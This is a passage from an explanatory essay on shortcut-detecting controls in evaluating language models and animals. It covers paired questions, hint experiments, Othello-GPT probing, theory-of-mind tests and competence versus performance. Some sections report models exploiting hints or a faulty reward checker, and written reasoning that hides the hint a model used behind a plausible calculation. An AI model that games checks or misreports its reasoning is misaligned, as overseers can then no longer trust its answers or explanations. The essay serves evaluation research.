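which is positive when a model prefers walking. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it's close. If a model had understood that the car must be there, s should be negative at every distance to the car wash, and distance shouldn't matter. In all seven models, however, the curve for the car wash had much the same shape as the one for coffee, only lower. Needing the car pushed the answer towards "drive" by a roughly constant amount, but the models still leaned towards "walk" when the distance was short.

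One model, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly answered "drive" to all six phrasings of the car-wash question, though its curve sloped like the others. Its initial preference for walking was weak, with s at about 0.9 for coffee 10 metres away. Needing the car lowered s by about 2.5, which was enough to produce the right answer even at the shortest distance. The other six models had stronger preferences for walking, which a similar shift couldn't overcome at short distances.

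To test more models, including those whose probabilities outsiders can't read, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions called CORE-100. The questions in each pair are almost identical, but a hidden requirement applies to only one. In one pair, the first question is about a couch, which is too heavy to carry, and the second is about a lamp. Changing that word reverses people's preferred choice. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which the judges largely agreed.

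Let p_A be how often a model chooses the demanding option when the requirement applies, and p_R how often it chooses it when the requirement doesn't. The paired score is the average accuracy over the two versions:

(p_A + (1 − p_R)) / 2

A model that always chooses the demanding option gets a perfect score on the first version and zero on the second, so its paired score is 0.5. The results below cover some of the ten models tested, using the versions available in July 2026.

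| Who answered | Demanding option when needed (p_A) | Demanding option when not needed (p_R) | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.921 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.933 |

All ten models scored higher on the first versions alone than on the pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on p_A alone but fourth on the paired score. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the same people's judgments determined which pairs were kept.

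The models' scores were still far above 0.5, so a general preference for caution explains only part of their success. They also still had trouble with questions like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination. On these questions, they chose the demanding option 73% of the time when it was needed, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of requirement. When someone needed new tyres fitted across the street, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

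Pairs can also help check whether a fix works. Li and colleagues had earlier tried telling models to list the conditions that must hold before giving an answer. On an unpaired set of 500 prompts, this raised the share that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%. On the pairs, GPT-5.4 chose the demanding option about as often as before when it was right, but about five percentage points more often when it was wrong. The two sets also differ in format and scoring, so the pairing may not fully explain the difference in results.

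The grader can make the same mistake as the models being tested. In one check, Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to grade answers and gave it each item's hidden requirement. On items where the requirement no longer applied, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong. When it was given only the question, the right answer and the model's response, it graded all 480 responses correctly.

Paired items cover only the differences their designers think to include. A model could pass the couch and lamp pair with a rough rule that couches need a vehicle and lamps don't, then fail if the couch is from a doll's house. Someone who suspects that rule would have to write another pair to test for it.

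### Cues from the questioner

Pfungst's questioners gave Hans the answer unintentionally. In hint experiments, researchers deliberately add a hint to the question. They then remove it to see whether the model relied on it, or make it false to see whether the model's answer changes to match.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, gave models difficult mathematics problems with the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by the right answer. They counted a response as a shortcut if the model was right with the hint but wrong without it. This is a removal test for each question, but one pair of attempts is weak evidence. A model that solves a problem 40% of the time, with or without the hint, will be right with it and wrong without it in 0.40 × 0.60 = 24% of pairs by chance. Repeating each condition many times would separate chance from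 the effect of the hint.

Even when a hint really does change a model's answer, the change isn't always a fault. A student who got 41 may reasonably check their work after hearing that a professor got 42. Following the hint is a shortcut only when the test is meant to measure whether the model can solve the problem itself.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues made the hint less obvious by using each problem's answer as its question number, so a problem whose answer was 42 would be question 42. They trained a small model by rewarding it for right answers. The model learned to use the number and earned higher rewards than a model trained without such hints. When the researchers removed the number or made it misleading, the model's performance collapsed.

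A third setting used a faulty automatic checker to assign rewards and put no hint in the question. The checker accepted any answer divisible by 5 as well as the correct one. The control was to mark the model's same answer again with a checker that accepted only the correct one.

Cues can also be less obvious than a professor's opinion or a question number. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) show in *Model Hypnosis* that inconspicuous wording choices can sway a model's answers.

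### Does the written reasoning mention the hint?

Unlike Hans, many language models write out how they reach an answer, but their reasoning can leave out a hint they used and present a plausible calculation instead. This makes it an unreliable check for cues. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, cite 2023 experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which the written reasoning depended on cues in the prompt, such as the order of the answer options, and models made up convincing arguments for wrong answers.

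Zhang and colleagues tested whether another model, GPT-4o, could tell from the written reasoning that a response was a shortcut. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, answered mathematics problems with the professor's hint, GPT-4o detected shortcuts with an F1 score of 0.64. Its lowest score was 0.38, on questions about code where the solution appeared at the start of the prompt without any explanation. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a newer model might do better.

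Their alternative was to measure when the model settled on its answer. They cut the written reasoning off after each step and looked at the probabilities of what the model would answer at that point. The spread of those probabilities is their *entropy*:

H = −Σ p ln p

The entropy H is about 0.69 when two answers are equally likely, and about 0.20 when one has a probability of 95% and the other 5%. Low entropy near the start of a response means that one answer already has most of the probability before the model has written most of its reasoning. Responses that depended on a hint tended to show this pattern, while entropy fell more gradually in other correct responses.

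This method had an F1 score of 0.73 for the professor's hint in mathematics and 0.75 for the hidden solution in code. For the professor's hint in code, it scored 0.633, hardly better than GPT-4o's 0.627. Some of its mistakes probably occur because a model can also be confident early when a problem is easy for it. Early confidence is therefore a reason to run the removal test on a response, but it doesn't adequately replace the test.

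A more direct control is to change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes too. Wang and colleagues did this with small models they trained on arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round after 96. Given 2 × 9 − 19, such a model should first write 18 − 19 and then 96, because −1 wraps round to 96. They replaced the first number in the middle step with a random one. If 18 is changed to 30, a model that uses its written step will answer 11, since 30 − 19 = 11, but a model that works straight from the question will still answer 96.

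When few of the written steps in the training data were wrong, the models used the step they had written. When the proportion of wrong steps passed a certain threshold, they ignored the written step and worked from the question, which had become the more reliable source of the answer. With no errors, both methods would have given perfect answers in training, but the models still learned to use the written step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, which favoured the intended solution here because getting from the written step to the answer takes one operation instead of two.

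Larger models' written reasoning can affect their answers too. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped the reasoning between multiple-choice questions. Accuracy for Llama 3 8B fell from 62.8% to 43.4%, and about half of its answers changed. When they did the same with a version of the model trained to reason in strings of numbers instead of words, accuracy stayed at about 61%, so its correct answers depended little on the particular numbers in the strings.

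## Can a shortcut explanation be refuted?

In most of the cases so far, the performer failed the controls. There would be little point in running controls that every performer failed. Pfungst accepted that Hans could have passed the card tests, and a century later a dog passed a very similar test.

### Rico and his toys

Rico was a border collie whose owners said he knew the names of over 200 objects, mostly children's toys and balls. They started teaching him when he was ten months old, by placing three objects around the flat and rewarding him with food or play when he fetched the one they asked for. An owner who knows which toy is right may glance at it, so Rico could easily have been responding to his owners' unintended cues, as Hans did, rather than to the names.

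Kaminski, Call and Fischer (2004), in *Word Learning in a Domestic Dog*, tested that explanation. They divided 200 of Rico's objects at random into 20 sets of ten. While the owner waited with Rico in one room, the experimenter laid out a set in another, then joined them and told the owner which two objects, chosen at random, to ask for. Rico searched the other room, where he couldn't see the owner or the experimenter. He brought the right object 37 times out of 40, compared with about four expected by chance.

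Hans had to watch his questioner until the last tap because he needed a signal to stop. Rico made his choice out of sight, so nobody could signal when he reached the right toy. A hint about the toy's position beforehand is also unlikely, because the owner wasn't in the room when the experimenter laid out the toys. Rico still chose correctly, though he should have failed if he had depended on his owner's movements.

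That refutes one shortcut explanation, but Kaminski and colleagues mention another. Rico might have treated "sock" as a complete command, "fetch-the-sock", without understanding that the word refers to an object. Hiding the owner doesn't rule this out, because a dog would bring the sock in either case. Kaminski and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence against this explanation, which was that Rico could also put an object in a box or take it to a particular person when told to.

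A later dog provided better evidence. *Vocabulary Learning in a Yorkshire Terrier* (Griebel and Oller, 2012) describes Pilley and Reid's work with Chaser, a border collie who learned over 1,000 names in three years of training for four to five hours a day. When Pilley and Reid told her to pick up a toy, touch it with her nose or touch it with her paw, she made no mistakes. If she had learned each name as a command to fetch, she should have fetched the toy whichever verb they used.

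### Did Rico learn a name in one go?

Kaminski and colleagues also claimed that Rico could learn a name from a single exposure (*fast mapping*), as small children seem to. In each of ten sessions, they put a new toy among seven familiar ones. The owner first asked for a familiar toy, to check that Rico wasn't just fetching whatever was new, and then asked for a toy using a name Rico had never heard. Rico brought the new toy in seven sessions, apparently by ruling out the others.

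Four weeks later, they tested whether he remembered the names. They put the toy he had fetched with four familiar toys and four he had never seen, and he chose correctly in 3 of 6 sessions. A dog picking at random among the five less familiar toys would do at least that well about one time in ten. With a fresh set of toys, tested after only ten minutes, he was right 4 times out of 6, which would happen by luck less than one time in fifty.

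Markman and Abelev (2004), in *Word learning in dogs?*, questioned whether Rico was reasoning by exclusion in the first stage. Griebel and Oller pointed out that he could pass the second stage without remembering the new toy's name, if he remembered that he had seen the toy before or got a reward for it. Either memory would set it apart from both the toys he knew well and the ones he had never seen.

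A shortcut explanation can be refuted, as tests of Bailey, a 12-year-old Yorkshire terrier, showed. Bailey knew the names of many toys. With her owner and the experimenter out of sight round a corner, she answered 92 of 97 requests correctly. She also got 13 of 16 right when the requests came from two people with different accents who had never given her commands before. That ruled out a cue peculiar to her owner's voice.

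After some training, Bailey passed both of Rico's tests with two new toys, a Triceratops and a Dora the Explorer. She was right in 8 of 11 exclusion trials and 6 of 10 memory trials. Griebel and Oller then put out only those two toys and had her owner ask for one by name. The toys were equally familiar, so she had to know which name went with which toy. She got 16 of 40 right, no better than chance.

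This shows that a dog can pass Rico's memory test without learning the names, so nobody has refuted the deflationary explanation of his fast mapping. Griebel and Oller note that Rico may still have learned them. Children can also choose correctly without learning the names. In an experiment by Wilkinson and colleagues that Griebel and Oller cite, two- to four-year-olds picked out new objects by exclusion, but fewer than half then got all four trials right when both new objects were among the choices.

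*Dogs with a large vocabulary of object labels learn new labels* (Dror, Miklósi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether dogs with an unusual talent for names could learn new ones by overhearing. According to *How dogs learn by overhearing*, a press release from Vetmeduni, the Vienna veterinary university behind the study, ten dogs heard their owners discuss two new toys with someone else, for a total of eight minutes per name. Seven learned the names, which they showed by fetching the toys from another room. Using two new toys matters because, as long as both are among the choices, a dog can't tell which one to bring just by remembering which toys are new.

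These results come from a few exceptional dogs. Dror stresses that most dogs don't learn names this way, so an owner who says a family pet knows names still has to show that the pet isn't watching the owner's face.

### Othello-GPT and the missing board

Othello is a game for two players on a board of 64 squares. To be legal, a move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can change discs on the far side of the board, so it's hard to work out the legal moves from a list of earlier ones without keeping track of the position.

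Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in games of Othello. It has the same kind of design as a language model, but it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. The network never received a picture of the board or a statement of the rules. After training, its first choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

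The shortcut explanation is that the network learned "surface statistics", a long list of correlations between moves, without a model of the game. In the simplest version, it memorised games. Li and colleagues tested this by removing every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, and training a new network on the rest. The new network chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time on sequences that were not in its training data. Memorising whole games can't explain this result, but subtler correlations could.

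To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers looked at its activations, the numbers each layer produces as it processes a move. They trained a *probe*, a separate small classifier, to predict from these numbers whether a given square was empty, black or white. A probe that always predicts "empty" is wrong 47% of the time.

| Network examined | Lowest error, linear probe | Lowest error, two-layer probe |
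|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is a control. Its activations still carry some information about the moves, and a powerful enough probe might work out the board from that information by itself. If the two-layer probe could do this, it should have done well on the untrained network too. It didn't, so training must have put the board into a form the probe could read.

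The linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, did badly on both, partly because of how the discs were labelled. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) report in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that when Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to classify the discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, accuracy rose above 99% from the end of the fourth layer on. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* explains that the network predicts moves for both colours, so it makes more sense for it to record which discs belong to the player about to move and which to the opponent.

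### Changing the board from inside

Reading a board from the activations doesn't prove that the network uses it. The heatmaps and silent recordings had a similar limitation, and Li and colleagues dealt with it by running a steering test. They took a position, picked one square, and altered the activations until the probe reported a different disc there. Each small step of the alteration was

x′ = x − α × ∂L/∂x

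where x is the list of activations, L measures how far the probe's reading is from the board the researchers want, and α is the size of the step. They repeated this in later layers, because those layers also draw on earlier moves, which still reflect the old board. Then they let the network finish and checked whether its predicted moves were legal on the altered board.

If the network predicted the next move directly from past moves, changing a stored board should not have made its predictions fit the new board. Without the change, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors when judged by the new board, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. With the change, the average fell to 0.12.

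They also tried 1,000 positions that can't arise in legal play, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. I find it hard to see how a list of correlations between moves could produce this result, since no game in the training data could have reached these positions.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the investigation with seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. The result therefore doesn't seem to be specific to one small network.

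### A board made of small rules

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) frames the question as whether Othello-GPT exploits superficial statistics or continuously maintains a representation of the board. Later work suggests that it may maintain this representation using rules that are themselves rather superficial.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, describes many separate rules that each cover a few squares. Under one rule, B4, C4 and D4 count as the opponent's if a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule doesn't depend on who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it sometimes gives the wrong answer, which later layers have to correct.

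The network seems to find legal moves in a similar way. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. For about three-quarters of them, the researchers found a unit in the network that detected the pattern, either alone or together with other patterns for the same square, with an F1 score above 0.99. Their best guess was that the network has only a collection of such rules, though they couldn't rule out that it had also learned a single compact method.

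A person can update the board after each move, but the network has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it can't process them one at a time. Applying many local rules at once may be a sensible way for it to track the board.

Singh and colleagues tested how much these rules matter. They found that simple decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the board, could predict the activity of 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer fairly well. They then switched off the units linked to one pattern that makes a move legal. For squares away from the centre, the probability of that move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with only 0.76% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The units are clearly related to their patterns, but switching them off usually didn't eliminate the move, so the network must have other ways of finding it.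 *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* also reports mild evidence against the idea that individual units carry out readable rules, although its author tested only a very specific set of rules.

The claim that Othello-GPT predicts moves without representing the board is false. A weaker claim has not been refuted, that the model never learned the general rule that a move must trap a line of discs and learned only how it applies in hundreds of particular places on the board. Some of what it learned looks like surface statistics. Certain units respond mainly to how many moves have been played, which helps it predict moves because edge moves are more often legal late in the game.

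This collection of rules may not count as a shortcut, because it so rarely fails. An error rate of 0.01% is about one illegal first choice in every 170 full-length games, though a short ordinary program would make none. The interim report suggests that the errors may come from rare positions that the local rules don't handle well. Someone could check this by seeing whether the errors involve the same few patterns.

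### The argument over theory of mind

*Theory of mind* is the ability to track what others believe and want. Psychologists often test it in children with a story about someone who has a false belief. In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a researcher at Stanford, claimed that theory of mind might have emerged in GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, as a by-product of training.

Heaven (2023), in *Large language models aren't people*, describes one of Kosinski's stories, in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, and she reads the label. GPT-3 completed a sentence about the bag's contents with "popcorn" and one about Sam's belief with "chocolate". Both answers are right, and giving both requires some way of separating the facts from Sam's belief about them.

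But a much simpler rule also produces those answers. It uses the word for the contents when a sentence is about the contents, and the word on the label when a sentence is about a belief. Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, changed the story so that this rule would fail. In one version the bag was transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn, and in another she couldn't read, so the label couldn't mislead her. GPT-3 got Sam's belief wrong whenever the story required a few extra steps of reasoning.

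Ullman's title, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, is broader than a result about GPT-3. GPT-3's failures on the altered stories were good evidence that its success on the originals didn't depend on a reliable grasp of what Sam could know, but they were weaker evidence about models Ullman hadn't tested.

Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested a wider range of models and tasks in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023). They found some theory-of-mind ability, but it wasn't robust, and the models had trouble with stories altered so that simple rules would fail. They concluded that the models relied on shallow heuristics. Their results cover only models available in 2023.

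Kosinski published a stricter version of his test in 2024, in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. It had 40 tasks, each with eight versions of a story, and a model had to get all eight right to pass the task. In some versions the character's belief was true, so a model that always gave the label as the belief would fail. A GPT-3 model from November 2022 passed 20% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 75%.

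The all-or-nothing scoring may make the difference look larger. If mistakes on the eight versions were independent, a model that passed 20% of the tasks would get about 82% of the versions right, and one that passed 75% would get about 96% right. Even so, GPT-4's score rules out the simple label rule for most of the tasks. It doesn't rule out every other shortcut, and it doesn't directly show how GPT-4 would have done on Ullman's stories, because Kosinski wrote his own controls.

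### When controls went both ways

James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people in *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (2024). GPT-4 did as well as people, and sometimes better, on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did badly on faux pas tests, which use stories where someone says something hurtful without realising it, while LLaMA2 did better than people on them.

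LLaMA2 outscored GPT-4 on a test of understanding faux pas, but Strachan and colleagues found that this advantage was illusory when they varied how likely it was that the speaker knew the hurtful fact. LLaMA2 may have scored well because it tended to say that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story. The same set of controls showed that GPT-4 could make the inference when asked what was more likely. It had scored poorly because it was reluctant to commit itself to a conclusion the story didn't state.

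Stories like these are also limited because a model only has to comment on what a character thinks. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instead had models play games in which the score depends on anticipating an opponent. They collected the data between August and October 2025.

In one game, the model played an employee who could work or shirk, against an employer who could inspect or not. The employer was a program that adapted to the employee's play. The researchers tested three of the models both with an ordinary prompt and with one that had them first predict what the employer would do.

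| Model | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, predicting first | Accuracy of its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | About chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | Not tested |

Neither GPT-5 nor GPT-4.1 with the prediction prompt differed significantly from the 67 people who played. All the others earned less than people did.

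The payoffs alone would be misleading. Gemini and DeepSeek earned much more when they predicted first, although their predictions were no use. Across the groups, players who switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more. Sohail and colleagues take this as a sign of strategic adaptation, but switching may also have helped by making players harder for the employer to predict, which they can do without thinking about the employer. GPT-4.1's predictions are better evidence that it was anticipating its opponent.

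The second game was rock-paper-scissors against opponents of three levels of sophistication. The simplest didn't model the other player, and the most sophisticated considered what the other player expected of it. The researchers replaced the names of the three moves with the letters J, Q and Z, because models have biases about the usual names. Random play breaks even on average, so being unpredictable isn't enough to do well. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to the opponent and did better than the human players.

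This is good evidence against the claim that GPT-5 can only repeat familiar stories about beliefs. It doesn't show whether GPT-5 represents an opponent's beliefs or just finds patterns in the opponent's moves. The game also doesn't repeat Ullman's test, so it can't show whether GPT-5 would pass that test. The results differed too much between models to support a general claim that language models have or lack theory of mind.

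### When the performer changes

Bailey failed the test with two toys, a Triceratops and a Dora the Explorer. Her owner kept both in Bailey's pile at home and played short naming games with them over the following weeks. In the last two sessions, which included some familiar toys to keep her interested, Bailey chose correctly between the two in 15 of 20 trials. Griebel and Oller's earlier conclusion was correct when they reached it, but it no longer held because she had since learned the names.

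Conclusions about language models go out of date faster, because each new model is a different network with different training, even if its name is similar. The GPT-4 model that passed 75% of Kosinski's tasks came only seven months after the GPT-3 model that passed 20%. In early 2023, Ullman's controls supported the claim that GPT-3 was following the wording of the stories, but anyone who made the same claim about GPT-4 that summer needed to run the controls again.

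A finding that a model doesn't rely on a shortcut can also become outdated, because a new round of training can introduce new cues, as happened with the accidental patterns in Tülu 3's training examples. GPT-5's results in the games therefore don't show that its successors will avoid shortcuts.

A control can also reveal something about the test itself, and that finding lasts longer. Ullman's changes to the popcorn story showed that a system can pass the original without reliably tracking what Sam could know. Passing the original therefore remains weak evidence of such tracking, however good later models become. Similarly, Bailey's results are a reason to doubt Rico's memory test even when another dog takes it.

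Running an old control on a new model isn't always enough, because the model may have been trained on the published questions and answers. GPT-4's training data ended in 2021. Heaven reports that when the engineer Horace He gave it coding problems from a competition website, it solved all 10 from before that year and none of the 10 from after. The later problems might have been harder, but a drop that large makes memorisation a serious possibility.

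A researcher who wants to repeat Ullman's test therefore needs new stories built on the same idea. For example, the bag could be transparent, but Sam could be on the phone with someone who reads her only the label. She would believe the bag held chocolate, and a model that had learned to answer "popcorn" whenever a bag is transparent would get it wrong.

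## Does failing a control show that the ability is missing?

Suppose a model gets the new story about Sam and the phone call wrong. Its earlier right answers now look less impressive, and many people would go further and conclude that it can't track beliefs at all. Grzankowski and colleagues call this kind of argument the *robustness strategy*. It has three steps:

1. If a model has an ability, it should succeed across all the kinds of task for which that ability is enough.
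2. The model fails at one of those tasks.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

Whether the first step is true depends on what "enough" means. To answer a question about Sam, a model also has to understand the wording, use the whole story, and give its answer in the form the tester wants. If "enough" means that nothing else can cause a failure, the first step is true, but the tester then has to show that nothing else did. If it only means that the task mainly tests that ability, the first step is false, because people who have the ability fail such tasks too.

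People readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even if they know it was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with a mistake language models make on a changed version of an old riddle. In the original, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured boy, "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Language models kept giving that answer when people changed the riddle so that the mother died instead. In both cases, a familiar question may trigger its usual answer too quickly. The models took a shortcut, but they might still reason well about families when the story doesn't resemble a famous riddle.

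In the second step, the tester has to decide which tasks are relevant. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If that discomfort is part of what a belief is, a system without it has no beliefs, however well it does on other tests. The tester also has to choose how unfamiliar the task should be. A story with only the characters' names changed may be too close to one in the training data, but people also do worse when a problem takes an unfamiliar form.

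How far confidence should fall depends on how likely an able system was to fail. If the tester starts out thinking that the model is as likely to have the ability as not, the chance that it has it after a failure is

P(fail | able) / (P(fail | able) + P(fail | unable))

How much a failed control lowers the chance that a model has the ability depends on how often a model with the ability would fail it. If that chance is 50% before the test, and a model with the ability would fail 10% of the time while one without it would fail 90% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to 10%. But if something about the test would make even a model with the ability fail 80% of the time, and the other figures stay the same, a failure lowers the chance only to 47%.

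### The letters in "strawberry"

Psychologists and linguists distinguish *competence*, what a system can do, from *performance*, what it does under particular test conditions. Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate the difference with the question of how many r's are in "strawberry", which language models have had difficulty answering.

If a language model miscounts the r's in "strawberry", that is weak evidence that it can't count. Before the model receives the word, a program splits it into chunks called tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and turns each into a number. These numbers don't show how many r's each chunk contains, so the model needs to have learned how the chunks are spelled, much as a person who only hears a word must know its spelling to count the r's.

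A tester can easily check whether tokenisation explains the miscounting by putting spaces between the letters, which usually gives each letter its own token. If the model still miscounts, tokenisation probably isn't the main problem. Whatever the cause, the original failure still matters to someone who wants to use the model to check spelling.

### Matching the conditions

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) asks when machines' strange errors reveal a deep difference from people and when they are only superficial. According to *Just aware enough* (2026), he argues that a fair comparison must account for the machine's particular constraints.

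Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, describes image networks that confidently put familiar labels on pictures that seemed meaningless to people. But the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person could say that a picture didn't look like anything. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a list too and asked them to guess the network's label, people guessed with high accuracy, so the labels were less strange than they had seemed. People can still tell a picture that merely resembles an object from a picture of that object, but nobody had trained the networks to make that distinction.

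In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) similarly found that a previously reported difference between people and machines in recognising objects did not hold up when the conditions were more equal.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the assumption that a model's failure always means it lacks the ability. One of their examples uses sentences with clauses inside other clauses, such as "The dogs that the boy near the cars likes are asleep", where the verb "are" has to agree with the distant word "dogs". Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled such sentences better than language models did, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did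 as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

The form of the answer can also hide an ability. Hu and Frank tested whether models were sensitive to the difference between "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They asked models which sentence was better and also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. Models often did better on the probability comparison. Answering the question requires a judgement about grammar, which is an *auxiliary demand*, something the task requires beyond the ability under test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about a false-belief test, where a model that can't answer in the required format may still give the right ending a higher probability.

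Sometimes a model fails only because it needs more computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe a model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone making lamps from glow sticks in jars, who "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few rounds it preferred "jars", and after more rounds the correct answer, "glow sticks". Only the number of rounds had changed, so the early mistake didn't show that the model was unable to answer.

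### When is an excuse testable?

A sceptic can reply that any failure can be excused. Von Osten's excuse was that Hans might be in the mood to play a prank, and a model's defender can blame the wording, the answer format or the amount of computation. If every failure is excused, no control can count against the ability. Success alone doesn't settle whether the ability is present either, as Da Pelo and colleagues argued about Centaur, so the claim of ability would then have little to do with evidence.

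Millière and Rathkopf give two conditions that help determine whether a model failed because of a task demand rather than because it lacks the ability. The demand must lower performance, and it must be conceptually independent of the ability under test. Hu and Frank's case meets both, because the models often did better when they didn't have to comment on grammar, which is a different ability from tracking it.

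Anyone who claims that a model failed for some reason other than lacking the ability has to name an obstacle that a tester can remove, and predict that the model will then succeed. Removing the obstacle must not do the model's work for it. If the task is to count the r's in "strawberry", the tester can put spaces between the letters, which doesn't reveal the answer, but can't supply a program that counts the r's. To check that the help doesn't give away the answer, the tester can give it to a system known to lack the ability, which should still fail.

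*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) raises a similar problem about removing help. If a model fails once researchers remove its memory, it may have been relying on the memory instead of the ability, or it may have the ability but need the memory to use it. The drop in the score is consistent with both explanations.

Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 analogy problems such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" and found that it did about as well as people or better. Mitchell (2026), in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, recounts how she and Martha Lewis then tested people and GPT models on the same kind of problem, using alphabets with the letters reordered or replaced by symbols. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the reordered alphabet requires counting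 positions, which the models couldn't do reliably without a tool, such as one for running Python programs.

That excuse is specific enough to test. For instance, researchers could print each letter's position beside it for both people and models. If the gap stayed the same, counting positions would be a poor explanation. If the gap closed, a critic could still say that finding your way around an unfamiliar alphabet is part of reasoning by analogy. An experiment can't settle what the ability includes, so both sides need to agree on that before anyone sees the results.

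### Right answers and stated rules

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, found that the format of a test could make the same models look better or worse than they were. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

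The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They presented the puzzles either as images or as text in which a number from 0 to 9 stood for each colour. The models had to produce the new grid and state the rule in words. The researchers judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong. Four of them separately classified 192 rules, and pairs agreed about 85% of the time on average.

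In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two, although the colour numbers were only meant as arbitrary labels. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appeared least often and take the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

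The results below are for models that could also run Python programs. For the text puzzles, the last column combines the study's separate figures for right and wrong answers.

| Model and format | Right answers | Intended rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 57% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 24% |
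| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 14% |

On the text puzzles, accuracy overstated how often o3 and Gemini found the intended rule. About 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. Claude also got some answers right with such rules, but it stated the intended rule on nearly 30% of the puzzles it got wrong, so overall it stated the intended rule about as often as it answered correctly.

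On the image puzzles, accuracy understated the reasoning ability of all three models. They often misread the size of the grid or put objects in slightly the wrong place. Without Python, o3 got 5.6% of the answers right, although it stated the intended rule about 30% of the time. Python raised its accuracy to 29.2%, probably because it let o3 use image-processing programs. This supports the explanation that poor vision was hiding some of o3's reasoning ability.

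The size of the gap is less certain. Stating the rule may be easier than producing the grid, because a person judging a rule can overlook loose wording, while one wrong square makes a grid wrong. It's also unclear whether the models used the rules they stated. The rule matched the model's own grid in over 90% of cases, whether or not the grid was correct. That is good evidence that the two were connected, but a model could also find the answer another way and then describe it.

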